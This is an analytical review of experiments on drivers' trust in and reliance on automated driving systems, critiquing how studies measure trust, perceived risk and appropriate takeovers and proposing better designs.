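In the 37-driver study, unreliable alarms lowered trust. Lower trust was appropriate because the alarms were worse, but it doesn't follow that drivers should have used the automation less. The errors were all false alarms, so a driver could search for letters until an alarm sounded and then look up. If seven alarms in ten are true, ignoring one loses 17.5 points on average (0.7 × 25), while looking up probably loses no more than a few letters. The best policy was therefore the same for reliable and unreliable alarms.

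It is also unclear how much trust should have fallen. Petersen and colleagues describe the worse alarms as 70% reliable, but the false ones were always the second, third and fifth of ten. The alarms were therefore right 40% of the time in the first half of the drive and 100% in the second. A driver who gave a high rating at the end might have been responding sensibly to the improvement.

The 2020 experiment by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues compared false alarms with misses, in which the system fails to detect an obstacle. Each drive had 12 events. Depending on the group, the system made no errors, four false alarms, four misses or two of each. Trust after the drive was lower with misses than with false alarms.

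This ranking fits the number of points each error would lose. Zhao and colleagues planned to deduct 5 points whenever the emergency brakes came on and to award 1 point per letter. Someone who looked up only for alarms would lose 20 points to four misses, and might lose 4 to 8 points to four false alarms, at one or two letters each. The ranking could reverse where the errors have different consequences, which may be why the evidence is mixed. Zhao and colleagues cite a study by Chancey and others in which false alarms affected trust more than misses did.

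A single trust score is a poor guide to how drivers should respond to these errors, because a driver should watch the road more after misses but check the road before acting on an alarm after false alarms. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which operators adapted in roughly these ways, although some ignored alarms altogether after false ones. Their own results cover only ratings, so they don't show whether reliance changed in either direction. The study also had no all-manual drive for comparison.

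The experiment in Los Angeles concerned failures that come with or without a warning. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, gave each participant four drives of about five minutes behind another vehicle. At some point in each drive, the automation began to follow more closely. In two drives, a message told the driver to brake when the gap became too small. In the other two, the driver had to notice unaided. After each drive, participants rated how well they understood the system, how far they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

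| | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 4.96 | 3.89 |
| Heavy traffic | 4.35 | 3.89 |

Drivers were right to trust the version with warnings more. A summary of what appears to be the same experiment, UC Davis' *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, gives a collision probability of 6% with warnings and up to 52% without. As with any trust rating, there is no way to tell whether a difference in trust of about one point on the scale is enough for such a large difference in risk. The ratings may also partly reflect whether participants crashed, since some gave them shortly after a crash.

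The collision figures don't show whether drivers should have taken over earlier. Participants practised manual driving through three junctions before the experiment, but they never drove the whole test scenario manually, so the 6% could be better or worse than they would have done themselves.

It is also unclear how dangerous the closer following was. Correa-Jullian and colleagues describe it as a TTC of 3.5 s, but TTC is infinite at a steady distance, so the figure may be a headway. At 58 km/h, that headway would be a gap of about 56 m, which few drivers would consider tailgating. A driver who noticed the change and left the automation on may have been right to do so at that moment, even if a crash followed when the lead vehicle slowed.

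Correa-Jullian and colleagues analyzed data from only 50 of the 72 volunteers. The drives they discarded included some in which switching the automation back on caused faults outside the scope of the study. This was reasonable for a study of takeovers, but it may have removed drivers who switched back and forth between manual and automated driving, whose decisions would be especially useful for judging reliance.

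### When ratings and choices differ

In the Austrian study, trust, takeovers and gaze all changed together between the first two drives. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues, 2021) found instead that what people said depended on how well the automation performed, while what they chose depended on their first impression of it.

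Forty-two students watched videos of a Level 3 car approaching hazards, such as a pedestrian or a broken-down lorry. Each student completed three sessions, and each session began with ten videos meant to bias their trust. The car handled all ten hazards for half the students, to make them over-trust it, and failed at all ten for the other half, to make them under-trust it. The next 20 videos contained one, four or six failures, depending on the session, giving an accuracy of 95%, 80% or 70%. The videos paused before the outcome, and students said whether they would take over. After seeing what happened, they could change their answer, and then they rated their trust.

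Trust ratings differed clearly between all three levels of accuracy, and the first ten videos had no significant overall effect on these ratings. Students' choices did not vary significantly with accuracy. Students who had first seen ten successes matched their choices to the car's behaviour more often, and changed their answers less often, than those who had first seen ten failures.

The order of the questions could explain much of this contrast, since students made their choice before seeing the outcome and gave their rating afterwards. Suppose everyone rates the car 5 after a success and 2 after a failure, regardless of earlier videos. The average rating would be 4.85 at 95% accuracy, 4.4 at 80% and 4.1 at 70%, so trust would seem to follow accuracy even though nobody had learned anything about the system. The results fit this explanation fairly well, since ratings dropped at each isolated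 failure and rose again with the next success. Ayoub and colleagues acknowledge that the timing may have contributed to the difference.

Ayoub and colleagues' measure of behaviour, the "agreement fraction", is also misleading. It is the share of videos in which the student's first choice matched what the car went on to do. They interpret it largely as reliance on the automation, but it is closer to a score for correct predictions. A student who asked to take over before every failure and at no other time would score 100%, the same as one who never took over from a car that never failed. A student who never took over would score 95% at the highest accuracy and 70% at the lowest, despite relying on the automation equally in both cases.

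The lack of a significant change in agreement therefore doesn't show that students failed to adjust their reliance. The study also can't show how often they should have taken over, because nobody drove. Its closest substitute for a manual baseline was asking students whether they thought they would have done better than the car, which measures confidence rather than skill.

Some methods hide differences between trust and behaviour. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), participants in a simulator pressed buttons to raise or lower their trust rating between 1 and 5 during automated driving. Whenever they drove by hand, the program set the rating to zero. This makes trust and reliance agree partly by definition, and a driver who trusts the car but takes over out of boredom is recorded as having no trust in it.

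### After a failure

In the third drive of the Austrian study, the rain stopped and the automation failed badly. The car swerved into the neighbouring lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time (about 700 m at motorway speed). Half the drivers experienced both failures in the first 10 km, and the rest experienced them in the last 12 km. Trust fell on average by 31% after early failures and 35% after late ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

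Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully over the rest of the drive. Monitoring went up and came back down faster. By the end, drivers watched the road no more than at the beginning.

Ebinger and colleagues suggest helping drivers to recalibrate after such a failure, because those who hesitate to use the automation lose its benefits for a while. This assumes that trust recovered too slowly, but it may have recovered too quickly. Trusting the car again was safe because the experimenters had programmed no more failures, but the drivers didn't know that. They had seen two serious failures in about four minutes, followed by about 11 minutes without one. If failures come at random, 11 minutes without one are still consistent with an average of one failure every three and a half minutes or so. The experimenters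 had also told drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, so the good performance on the first drive was little reason for confidence on the third.

A driver who worked out why the car had swerved, and saw that the cause was gone, would have had a better reason to trust it again. But nobody explained the swerve to the drivers. Without an explanation, continuing to watch the road more than they had before the swerve would have taken little effort as a precaution, even if taking over was not worthwhile.

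Trust also changed quickly in the video experiment. After ten failures in a row, the average rating was between 1.6 and 1.8, but one video later it was between 3.3 and 3.9, close to the middle of the scale, which seems high given the car's record. After ten successes, ratings fell by about one point when the accuracy was 80% or 70%, and did not change significantly when it was 95%. Ayoub and colleagues conclude that students adjusted by about the second video after the successes and the fourth after the failures. But their curves average each rating with up to four neighbouring ones, so a difference of two videos is too small to read from them.

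In the Los Angeles experiment, four failures in four short drives changed people's opinions of automated driving in general. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle fell from 74% before the drives to 28% afterwards. Such a low opinion was warranted for the simulated car, which had failed in every drive, but less clearly warranted for other cars. Participants also became much less willing to let automation drive in bad weather, although the experiment varied only traffic and warnings. The final survey came straight after the last drive, so it doesn't show how long the change lasted.

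### What a clear verdict requires

To judge whether drivers relied on automation appropriately, a study needs known automation failure rates in each context, manual drives on the same route, real freedom to switch between manual and automated control, stakes that participants feel, and enough decisions per person. The table compares the five studies on all of these except failure rates. "Events" are the hazards, alarms or failures that each participant faced across all drives or videos.

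| Study | Manual drive | Freedom to switch | Pay tied to performance | Events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ebinger and colleagues | No | Yes | Announced for one drive | 6 |
| Ayoub and colleagues | No | Hypothetical | No | 90 |
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2021 | No | Yes | Bonuses | 40 |
| Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2020 | No | Yes | Bonuses planned | 24 |
| Correa-Jullian and colleagues | Practice only | Yes, automation preferred | No | 4 |

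Simulators make it easy to set failure rates, but the order of failures also needs care. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) compared false alarms with misses by placing four errors of one type among eight takeover requests, always in second, third, fifth and sixth place. This makes the two groups comparable, but everyone finishes with two correct requests. Using several orders, each given to the same number of people in both groups, would keep the comparison fair without making the system improve towards the end for everyone. The failure rate should also differ between contexts, for example 10% in gusts and 1% in calm air, to test whether drivers know where the automation is weak.

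Manual drives take little extra time. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026), each participant drove one trial by hand before eight with automation. Because the manual trial always came first, practice could affect the comparison, and one trial gives only a rough estimate of skill. The 2019 case study included the counterpart to a manual drive, a mode in which the car ignored the driver's steering and pedals. A study with both would have the fixed-control drives needed to score the automation and the driver separately.

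Drivers are free to switch only if manual and automated driving are both available and reasonable. In the 37-driver study, the car couldn't get past a stopped vehicle by itself, so drivers had to take over there regardless of how they judged the risk. Correa-Jullian and colleagues let participants take over at any time but told them that automated driving was preferred, so some may have left the automation on to be cooperative.

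Stakes affect which choice is right as well as how seriously people take it. The penalty for an emergency stop was worth 25 letters in the first Michigan experiment and 5 in the plan for the second. Suppose that watching the road closely makes a driver miss 10 letters but prevents one emergency stop. The driver gains 15 points under the first scheme and loses 5 under the second. A participant who ignores the road may therefore be relying on the automation correctly for earning money, though not for road safety. The penalties should make a crash far worse than a few missed letters, and the analyst should judge participants by the scheme they were given.

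The number of decisions each driver makes limits what a study can conclude about that driver. If a driver chooses wrongly at one of four hazards, the mistake rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 81%. With 10 mistakes at 40 hazards, the rate is still 25%, but the interval narrows to about 13% to 41%.

Estimating performance takes even more data, although the analyst can pool data across drivers. Suppose the automation fails at 4% of hazards and people fail at 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,140 independent hazards with the automation and another 1,140 with manual driving. Forty drivers could provide them if each met 29 hazards in each mode before making any of the free choices that the study is meant to judge.

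## Separating misplaced trust from other causes of reliance

People can over-rely on automation without over-trusting it. A driver may know how often the automation fails and still leave it on because they doubt their own driving, haven't noticed the danger or are busy with something else. The remedy depends on the cause. Showing drivers how the system fails may correct over-trust, but it doesn't help a driver who left the automation on because they didn't see a pedestrian.

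Each cause should leave a different sign:

| Cause | Sign that points to it |
|---|---|
| Over-trust | The driver overestimates how often the automation succeeds, and relies on it less after seeing the true figures |
| Misjudged danger | The driver underrates the hazard itself, and is also careless about it when steering by hand |
| Low confidence in own driving | The driver judges the automation accurately but expects to do worse by hand |
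| Workload | Reliance changes when a second task starts or stops, while trust stays the same |
| Habit | The driver switches at the usual places even after noticing that the automation has changed |
| Curiosity | Engagements are short, come early and become rarer with experience, and the driver watches closely |
| Effort of switching | The driver tends to stay in whichever mode is already on, and switches more when the controls are easier to use |

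These signs follow from what each cause means. They are not validated tests, and several causes can act at once.

### Trust minus self-confidence

Low self-confidence is the easiest of the rival causes to put into a formula. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Gao and Lee in which a person's preference for automation equals their trust in it minus their confidence in doing the task by hand.

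Suppose two drivers both have a preference of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. One has a trust of 0.9 and a self-confidence of 0.7, and the other has a trust of 0.6 and a self-confidence of 0.4. If the automation deserves a trust of 0.6, only the first driver over-trusts it. The second is right to rely on it if they drive as badly as they think. But if their skill justifies a self-confidence of 0.8, they over-rely because they underrate themselves, and a warning about the automation would not correct that.

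In the same model, trust follows belief with a delay:

T(*n*) = (1 − *s*) × T(*n* − 1) + *s* × B(*n*) + noise

B is what the person currently believes about the automation's capability, and *s* is how quickly trust moves toward B. Suppose *s* is 0.2, self-confidence is 0.6 and trust is 0.9 when the driver learns something that cuts B to 0.4. Ignoring the noise, trust takes five steps to fall below 0.6. Until then, the driver keeps relying on automation they already believe is less capable than they are. In a short recording, this looks the same as habit. A longer recording can distinguish them, because slow trust eventually changes the driver's behaviour and a habit may not.

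### Workload, curiosity and effort

Workload can raise or lower reliance. A busy driver may hand over the steering to free some attention, or may be too busy to turn the automation on. The best check is to compare the same driver on the same road with and without a second task. If reliance changes but the driver's rating of the automation does not, trust is a poor explanation for the change.

Tiredness and boredom may also lead people to use automation that they don't consider very reliable. In Stapel, Gentner and Happee's *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation* (2022), participants drove a car with Level 2 automation on public roads. Afterwards, they rated their willingness to use the automation when tired at 71% on average, and when bored at 67%, but rated its reliability at only 54%.

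Curiosity should fade as the driver learns what the system does, so it matters most in the first minutes with a new system. An analyst can estimate its effect by giving drivers a long practice session and checking whether the early burst of switching disappears.

An experimenter can test whether the effort of switching affects reliance by starting some drives with the automation on and others with it off. Suppose a driver has it on during a certain gust in 80% of the drives that began with it on, but in only 30% of those that began with it off. Trust can't explain the difference if the driver knows the system equally well in both sets of drives. The effort of switching could explain it, but so could a habit of leaving the car as it is. To separate the two, the experimenter can move the switch from a menu to the steering wheel, which should weaken an effect of effort but leave a habit mostly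 intact.

The effort of switching can also make reliance appropriate. If taking over for an eight-second hazard would save 0.2 points of expected loss, but switching the automation off and on again takes effort worth 0.3 points, leaving it on is the better choice. This holds only if the analyst counts saved effort as a benefit.

### What makes a moment feel dangerous

Misjudged danger needs closer attention because felt danger and trust are hard to separate. In *Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation*, He, Stapel and colleagues (2022) had 25 people supervise a simulated Level 2 car on a motorway. In nine events, a car merged 5, 15 or 25 m ahead, then had to brake because the vehicle in front of it braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s². In a tenth event, the vehicle ahead braked hard without any merging. Each participant experienced all ten events twice, in random order. After each event,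 the experimenter asked how dangerous it had been and how much the participant trusted the automation.

The formula that best predicted perceived risk, on a scale from 0 to 10, was:

perceived risk = 9.38 − 2.47 × log(smallest gap) − 0.038 × years licensed − 0.20 × braking + 0.47 × gender

Braking is a negative acceleration, so harder braking raises the result. If the logarithm is natural, which fits the scale, halving the gap adds 1.7 points. Braking at 8 instead of 2 m/s² adds 1.2, and 20 more years of driving experience subtract about 0.8. Women gave slightly higher ratings than men, but only six women took part.

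For trust, the formula was:

trust = 8.78 − 6.27 / (smallest TTC) + 0.125 × braking + 0.016 × years licensed + 0.37 × repetition

A drop in the smallest time to collision (TTC) from 5 s to 2 s lowers trust by 1.9 points, and meeting an event for the second time raises trust by about 0.4 points.

Both formulas predict average ratings much better than individual ones. They explained 94% of the variation in average perceived risk between events and 86% of the variation in average trust, but only 49% and 42% of the variation in individual ratings. The typical error for one person's rating of perceived risk was 1.8 points, about the same as the effect of halving the gap. An analyst can use the risk formula to identify the events most people find frightening, but not to conclude that a particular driver must have been frightened. The fit also leaves out three participants whose gap to the car ahead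 fell almost to zero, so it provides little evidence about the most dangerous moments.

Averaged over participants, trust and perceived risk had a correlation of −0.92, and variables that predicted one also predicted the other, which makes misplaced trust hard to diagnose. The experimenters had programmed no failures, yet trust fell after dangerous events. Participants may have blamed the automation for what other drivers did, or they may have judged it fairly, since it reacted to a merging car only when the car's centre had crossed the lane line. We can't tell which from the ratings, because a low trust rating just after a scare may mostly reflect how frightened the participant was.

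He and colleagues also looked for signs of perceived risk that don't require asking participants, and braking was the most useful. The seven people who braked at least once reported more risk and less trust than the others, but the other 18 never braked, so little can be inferred from a person not braking. Pupils widened along with perceived risk in the most critical events, but this pattern appeared only in averages over participants. Across 397 individual events, the correlation between pupil dilation and peak perceived risk was 0.03. Heart rate rose after the events, but no more after dangerous ones than after mild ones.

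### Perceived risk on the road

In the study by Stapel and colleagues, 30 people drove an 83 km route on real roads near Delft and Rotterdam, in a Toyota Corolla with adaptive cruise control and steering support. Participants switched between manual and automated driving when instructed, so the study covers their feelings and supervision rather than their choice to switch. Every 40 seconds, they rated their trust in the situation and, if the automation was on, their trust in it. They also pressed a sensor with their thumb whenever they felt at risk.

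On quiet motorways, the automation cut the number of headways below 0.8 s from 81 to 11 per hour, but participants did not report less risk. Stapel and colleagues conclude that the automation removes a danger that drivers hardly notice, whereas drivers often notice a short TTC. This overstates how often drivers notice a short TTC, since participants pressed the sensor in only 5.3% of the moments with a TTC below 3 s, compared with 3.2% of the short headways.

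The drivers may have felt more risk than they reported. Half said they sometimes forgot to press the sensor, half said they sometimes pressed it late, and only eight reported no difficulty. In the simulator, where participants didn't have to drive, readings from the same kind of sensor had matched spoken ratings almost perfectly on average. On a real road, an analyst can't assume that a driver who didn't press the sensor felt safe.

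Physiological measures did no better. Skin conductance gave the clearest response, but that response stood out from normal variation in fewer than half of the risky events. Stapel and colleagues then trained a neural network on ten-second stretches of skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It labelled 59% of the risky events as risky, but also 36% of the uneventful stretches. If one stretch in 20 were risky, only about 8% of the stretches it labelled risky would be.

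Participants rated their trust in the situation about 8 percentage points higher than their trust in the automation. Stapel and colleagues attribute the difference to participants' confidence in their own driving. That explanation is plausible for a system that the driver must supervise, but predictable traffic could have the same effect. Asking drivers directly about their own ability would be a better test.

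Participants also moved their feet away from the pedals more on the busy motorway than on the quiet one. The busy stretch always came later in the drive, so they probably just wanted to stretch their legs. Although the movement looks like growing reliance, their trust in the automation had not changed, and changes in a person's trust did not correlate with changes in how long their feet were away.

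### The driver's risk field

With a model of felt danger, an analyst would not need a rating at every moment. One candidate is the driver's risk field, a map of how much an obstacle at each point on the road ahead would concern the driver. According to He and colleagues, Kolekar and others fitted the original version to drivers' spoken ratings and their manual steering around obstacles.

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening*, use a revised field with this form:

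field(*s*, *t*) = *a*(*s*) × exp(−*t*² / 2σ²)

Here *s* is the distance ahead along the car's path and *t* is the distance to the side. The height *a* shrinks to zero at a maximum distance that grows with speed. The width σ grows with distance and steering angle, because the driver is less sure where the car will be. The field is then multiplied by a physical cost, which depends on the other vehicle's kinetic energy and the relative speed.

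Suppose the field has a height of 0.5 and a width of 1.5 m at 20 m ahead of the car, and the cost of hitting a certain vehicle is 10. If the vehicle is on the car's path, the combined risk is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it is 3 m to the side, the field falls to 0.07 and the risk to 0.7.

The cost includes kinetic energy as a logarithm, so that term grows much more slowly than the energy itself. When a 1,500 kg car doubles its speed from 10 to 20 m/s, its energy quadruples, but the term rises by only 12%. By contrast, under the fourth-power model of fatal crashes, doubling delta-v makes a death 16 times as likely.

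Xiong and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the combined risk from vehicles' past movements and tested it on labelled conflicts at busy urban junctions. Given one dangerous and one safe case, the network ranked the dangerous one higher 79% of the time, compared with 73% for the next-best measure and 68% for time headway. However, 98 of the 100 cases that time headway ranked highest were dangerous, slightly more than the network's 95.

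These results support using the model to find dangerous scenes, but they don't show that it predicts what drivers feel, because the study collected no driver ratings. Multiplying the felt and physical parts is also a mistake when diagnosing reliance, because the product can be near zero for a danger the driver may overlook. For example, a lorry closing fast from behind is physically dangerous but lies outside a field that covers only the road ahead. An analyst should keep the two parts separate and study the difference between them.

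### When felt and estimated danger differ

An experimenter cannot locate a driver's mistake from a single rating of danger, because the rating combines beliefs about the road with beliefs about the car. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb has a 20% chance of stepping out, and the automation fails to stop for 10% of pedestrians who do. The chance of a collision is 2% with the automation on. An attentive driver would fail to stop for 5%, so the chance would be 1% with that driver in control. Three drivers leave the automation on, and afterwards the experimenter asks each to estimate how likely the pedestrian was to step out and how likely the automation was to fail to stop if that happened.

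| | Pedestrian steps out | Automation then fails | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst's estimate | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Driver E | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Driver F | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Driver G | 20% | 10% | 2% |

E and F perceive the same low risk, so a question such as "How dangerous was that?" would not have distinguished them. Only E over-trusts the automation. F knows the automation's weakness but has misread the pedestrian. E needs to learn how the car fails, while F would benefit more from a display that highlights people near the road.

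G has both estimates right, so neither over-trust nor misjudged danger explains the choice. The next question is how well G expects to do without the automation. If G expects to miss 15% of pedestrians who step out, the cause is low self-confidence. If G expects to miss 5%, then workload, habit or the effort of switching becomes a more likely cause.

The same reasoning applies to needless takeovers. A driver who grabs the wheel beside every lorry may trust the automation as much as it deserves but overestimate the danger from lorries.

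Real drivers won't give such neat percentages. An experimenter can more realistically ask about the road and the car separately and compare each answer with the same driver's answers at other moments. F should rate the pedestrian as less dangerous than hazards with a similar estimated risk. One low rating is weak evidence, because the formula for perceived risk is typically off by 1.8 points. Hindsight can also bias answers given after the event, so the experimenter should pause the simulation before the outcome.

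### A trust score that rises as automation gets worse

Some researchers compute trust from behaviour instead of asking. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues propose a score for the leader-follower experiment with three factors:

trust score = average relative risk × reliance × automation's share of lost points

Suppose a driver has the automation on for 80% of the drive. With bad automation, relative risk is 2 and the automation accounts for 70% of the lost points, so the score is 2 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 1.12. With good automation, relative risk is 0.5 and the automation accounts for 20% of the lost points, so the score is 0.08. The driver relied on both equally, but the score is 14 times as high for the bad automation, which deserved less trust.

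This makes sense for over-trust, though not for trust as an attitude, because someone who trusts bad automation too much would probably use it heavily. But the score is closer to an index of over-reliance, because none of its factors measures an attitude. A nervous driver who knows exactly how bad the automation is but uses it just as much would get the same 1.12.

The score is flawed partly because the automation's share of lost points grows with the time it is on. If the driver and the automation lose points at the same rate, and relative risk corrects for exposure and so equals 1, the share equals reliance and the score equals reliance squared. A driver with a reliance of 0.8 then scores 0.64 and one with 0.4 scores 0.16, although neither choice loses more points than the other. The score also fails to detect under-trust, because a driver who never uses excellent automation scores zero,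 the same as one who wisely avoids terrible automation.

### Predicting use is not measuring trust

In a later poster on the same 16 drivers, Bustamante Orellana and Kang replaced the product with a weighted sum of performance, risk and reliance. They then used this sum in random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a driver would use the automation. They chose the weights that gave the most accurate predictions. Adding the trust measures improved accuracy significantly, and the measure over the shorter timescale mattered most. They concluded that the weighted sum is a robust estimate of trust.

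Past reliance predicts future reliance whatever its cause, so the conclusion doesn't follow. If a driver switches modes six times in a 12-minute drive, a program that predicts "no change" every second would be right 99% of the time without any information about trust. Choosing the weights by accuracy makes the problem worse, because habit or reluctance to switch would raise accuracy just as well as trust and would be mislabeled as trust.

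The poster's rankings suggest that the trust estimate reflects something other than trust. With the unreliable speed assistant, the low-scoring drivers had the highest estimated trust and the high-scoring drivers the lowest. But if these are the same groups as in the earlier analyses, the low scorers used that assistant for only 22% of the drive and the high scorers for 65%. Drivers who mostly did not use the assistant would then be rated as trusting it most, perhaps because they lost so many points.

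Predicting when a driver is about to take over is still useful, because the car could prepare for it. But to show that a predictor measures trust, researchers would have to test it on the moments when drivers switch, on drivers whose data were not used to build it, and against trust ratings that were also excluded.

### Estimating trust as a hidden state

A more careful approach treats trust as something nobody can observe directly but that leaves traces in both ratings and behaviour. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, track three such hidden states: trust, perceived risk and mental workload. Each follows the same kind of equation, updated every second:

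T(*k* + 1) = *a* × T(*k*) + *b* × *d*(*k*) + *c*

The input *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The model predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above that driver's threshold for it, or if perceived risk is below that driver's threshold for risk. The model has 12 numbers to fit for each driver.

Suppose *a* is 0.95, *b* is −0.02 and *c* is 0.04. On ordinary roads, trust settles at 0.8. In a construction zone, it falls towards 0.4, dropping below a threshold of 0.7 after six seconds. The driver then takes over, unless perceived risk is still low or workload is high. If workload keeps the automation on, the model has identified a cause of reliance other than misplaced trust.

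Sixteen people drove a simulated Level 3 car through a town with construction zones, switching the automation on and off as they liked. At some junctions, the simulation paused while they rated their trust, perceived risk and workload from 0 to 100. In the fitted models, trust alone determined switching for six drivers, perceived risk alone for three, both for two, and trust with workload for one. For the other four, no state crossed a threshold.

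These labels are uncertain because construction zones tend to lower trust and raise perceived risk at the same time, so either threshold could often explain the same takeover. Telling the two explanations apart would require events that change only trust or only perceived risk, such as a fault on an empty road or a hazard that the automation visibly handles well.

The model matched reliance in more than 80% of seconds for 13 of the 16 drivers. Two of these matches were perfect, but only because the drivers never switched and the model predicted no change. The model was less accurate on data it had not been fitted to. For the seven drivers it fitted best, Jeevanandam and Jain refitted it on the first half of the data and tested it on the second. Accuracy was 82 to 100% for four drivers and 36 to 67% for the other three. In the most convincing case, the model used about five minutes of earlier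 driving to predict a driver's three takeovers in the second half.

Their follow-up, *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026), estimates a range of possible values instead of a single one. Every second, it works in three steps:

1. Move the previous range forward with the driver's fitted equations, and widen it to allow for error.
2. Remove values that don't fit whether the automation is on or off.
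3. When the driver gives a rating, remove values that don't fit the rating either.

If nothing is left, the program refits the model at the next rating. The method needs only limits on the errors, which is useful because a few minutes of one person's driving is too little data to estimate their full distribution.

The analysis covers 15 of the 20 participants, leaving out three who didn't switch during the first part of the drive and two who crashed. For 11 of the 15, the estimated range agreed with at least 75% of the later ratings. Most of the results are multiples of 25%, so they probably rest on about four ratings per driver. A wide range is also more likely to agree with the ratings. One driver's estimates agreed with every rating but covered 38% of all possible values, so it is far more impressive that another's agreed with every rating while covering only 0.4%.

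The estimator also predicted reliance. Given one second with the automation on and one with it off, it assigned the first a higher probability of the automation being on 74% of the time when predicting 15 seconds ahead, and 82% of the time at 60 seconds. A standard probabilistic method, the particle filter, reached 72% and 76%. Surprisingly, predictions improved with distance, possibly because longer horizons leave out a harder early part of the test. Results varied so much between drivers that the two-point difference at 15 seconds is little evidence that the estimator predicts better than the particle filter.

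A more serious limit of both studies is that they could not observe over-trust, because the automation completed the whole route without an error. The thresholds indicate when a driver relies on the automation but not when the driver should. To diagnose over-trust, an analyst would have to run the estimator with automation that fails in some contexts and compare estimated trust with the automation's measured performance in those contexts. The estimates also depend on the driver's own ratings, in which trust is hard to distinguish from fear.

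### Each driver's own baseline

The fitted numbers differed widely between drivers, and the facial-expression study of the leader-follower experiment gives another reason to treat drivers separately. Neubauer and colleagues sorted 19 drivers into four groups by age, personality, response to uncertainty, and baseline trust, stress and workload. They then compared how each group's ratings changed from baseline.

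- **Novelty seekers (6 drivers):** older, outgoing and keen on change. They trusted good automation more and reacted less to bad automation.
- **Anxious about uncertainty (6):** any automation raised their stress, and their trust fell sharply with the unreliable full assistant.
- **Agreeable but fond of predictability (3):** automation generally lowered their stress, but they lost trust when the full assistant became erratic.
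- **Young and uneasy (4):** they disliked uncertainty and scored highest on neuroticism, and bad automation lowered their trust.

Neubauer and colleagues suspected that the novelty seekers might be prone to over-trust. Curiosity would explain their heavy use of automation equally well, and their ratings alone can't rule it out.

A webcam recorded the drivers' faces, and software estimated the movement of individual facial muscles. Certain combinations counted as emotions, such as raised cheeks and lip corners for happiness. The novelty seekers showed more happiness and contempt than everyone else, and the third group showed less anger, fear and surprise. But expressions had no clear relation to the type or reliability of the automation. They didn't match driving errors either, since the first two groups had the most expressive faces, while the first and fourth made the most errors.

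An expression score is therefore hard to interpret without the driver's own baseline. If a driver's fear score averages 0.2 when steering by hand and rises to 0.5 with the automation on, the automation may well be the reason. A score of 0.5 is not evidence about trust if the driver also scores 0.5 when steering by hand. Even a real change could come from glare or concentration, which can lower the brow, and a lowered brow counts towards both anger and fear.

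The four groups are too small to provide baselines for new drivers. Part of the difference between them may also be a statistical artefact, because Neubauer and colleagues used the starting ratings both to form the groups and to measure change. Unusually high starting ratings tend to be followed by ratings closer to the average, whatever the automation does. A safer baseline comes from several earlier drives by the same person, some by hand and some with automation of known quality.
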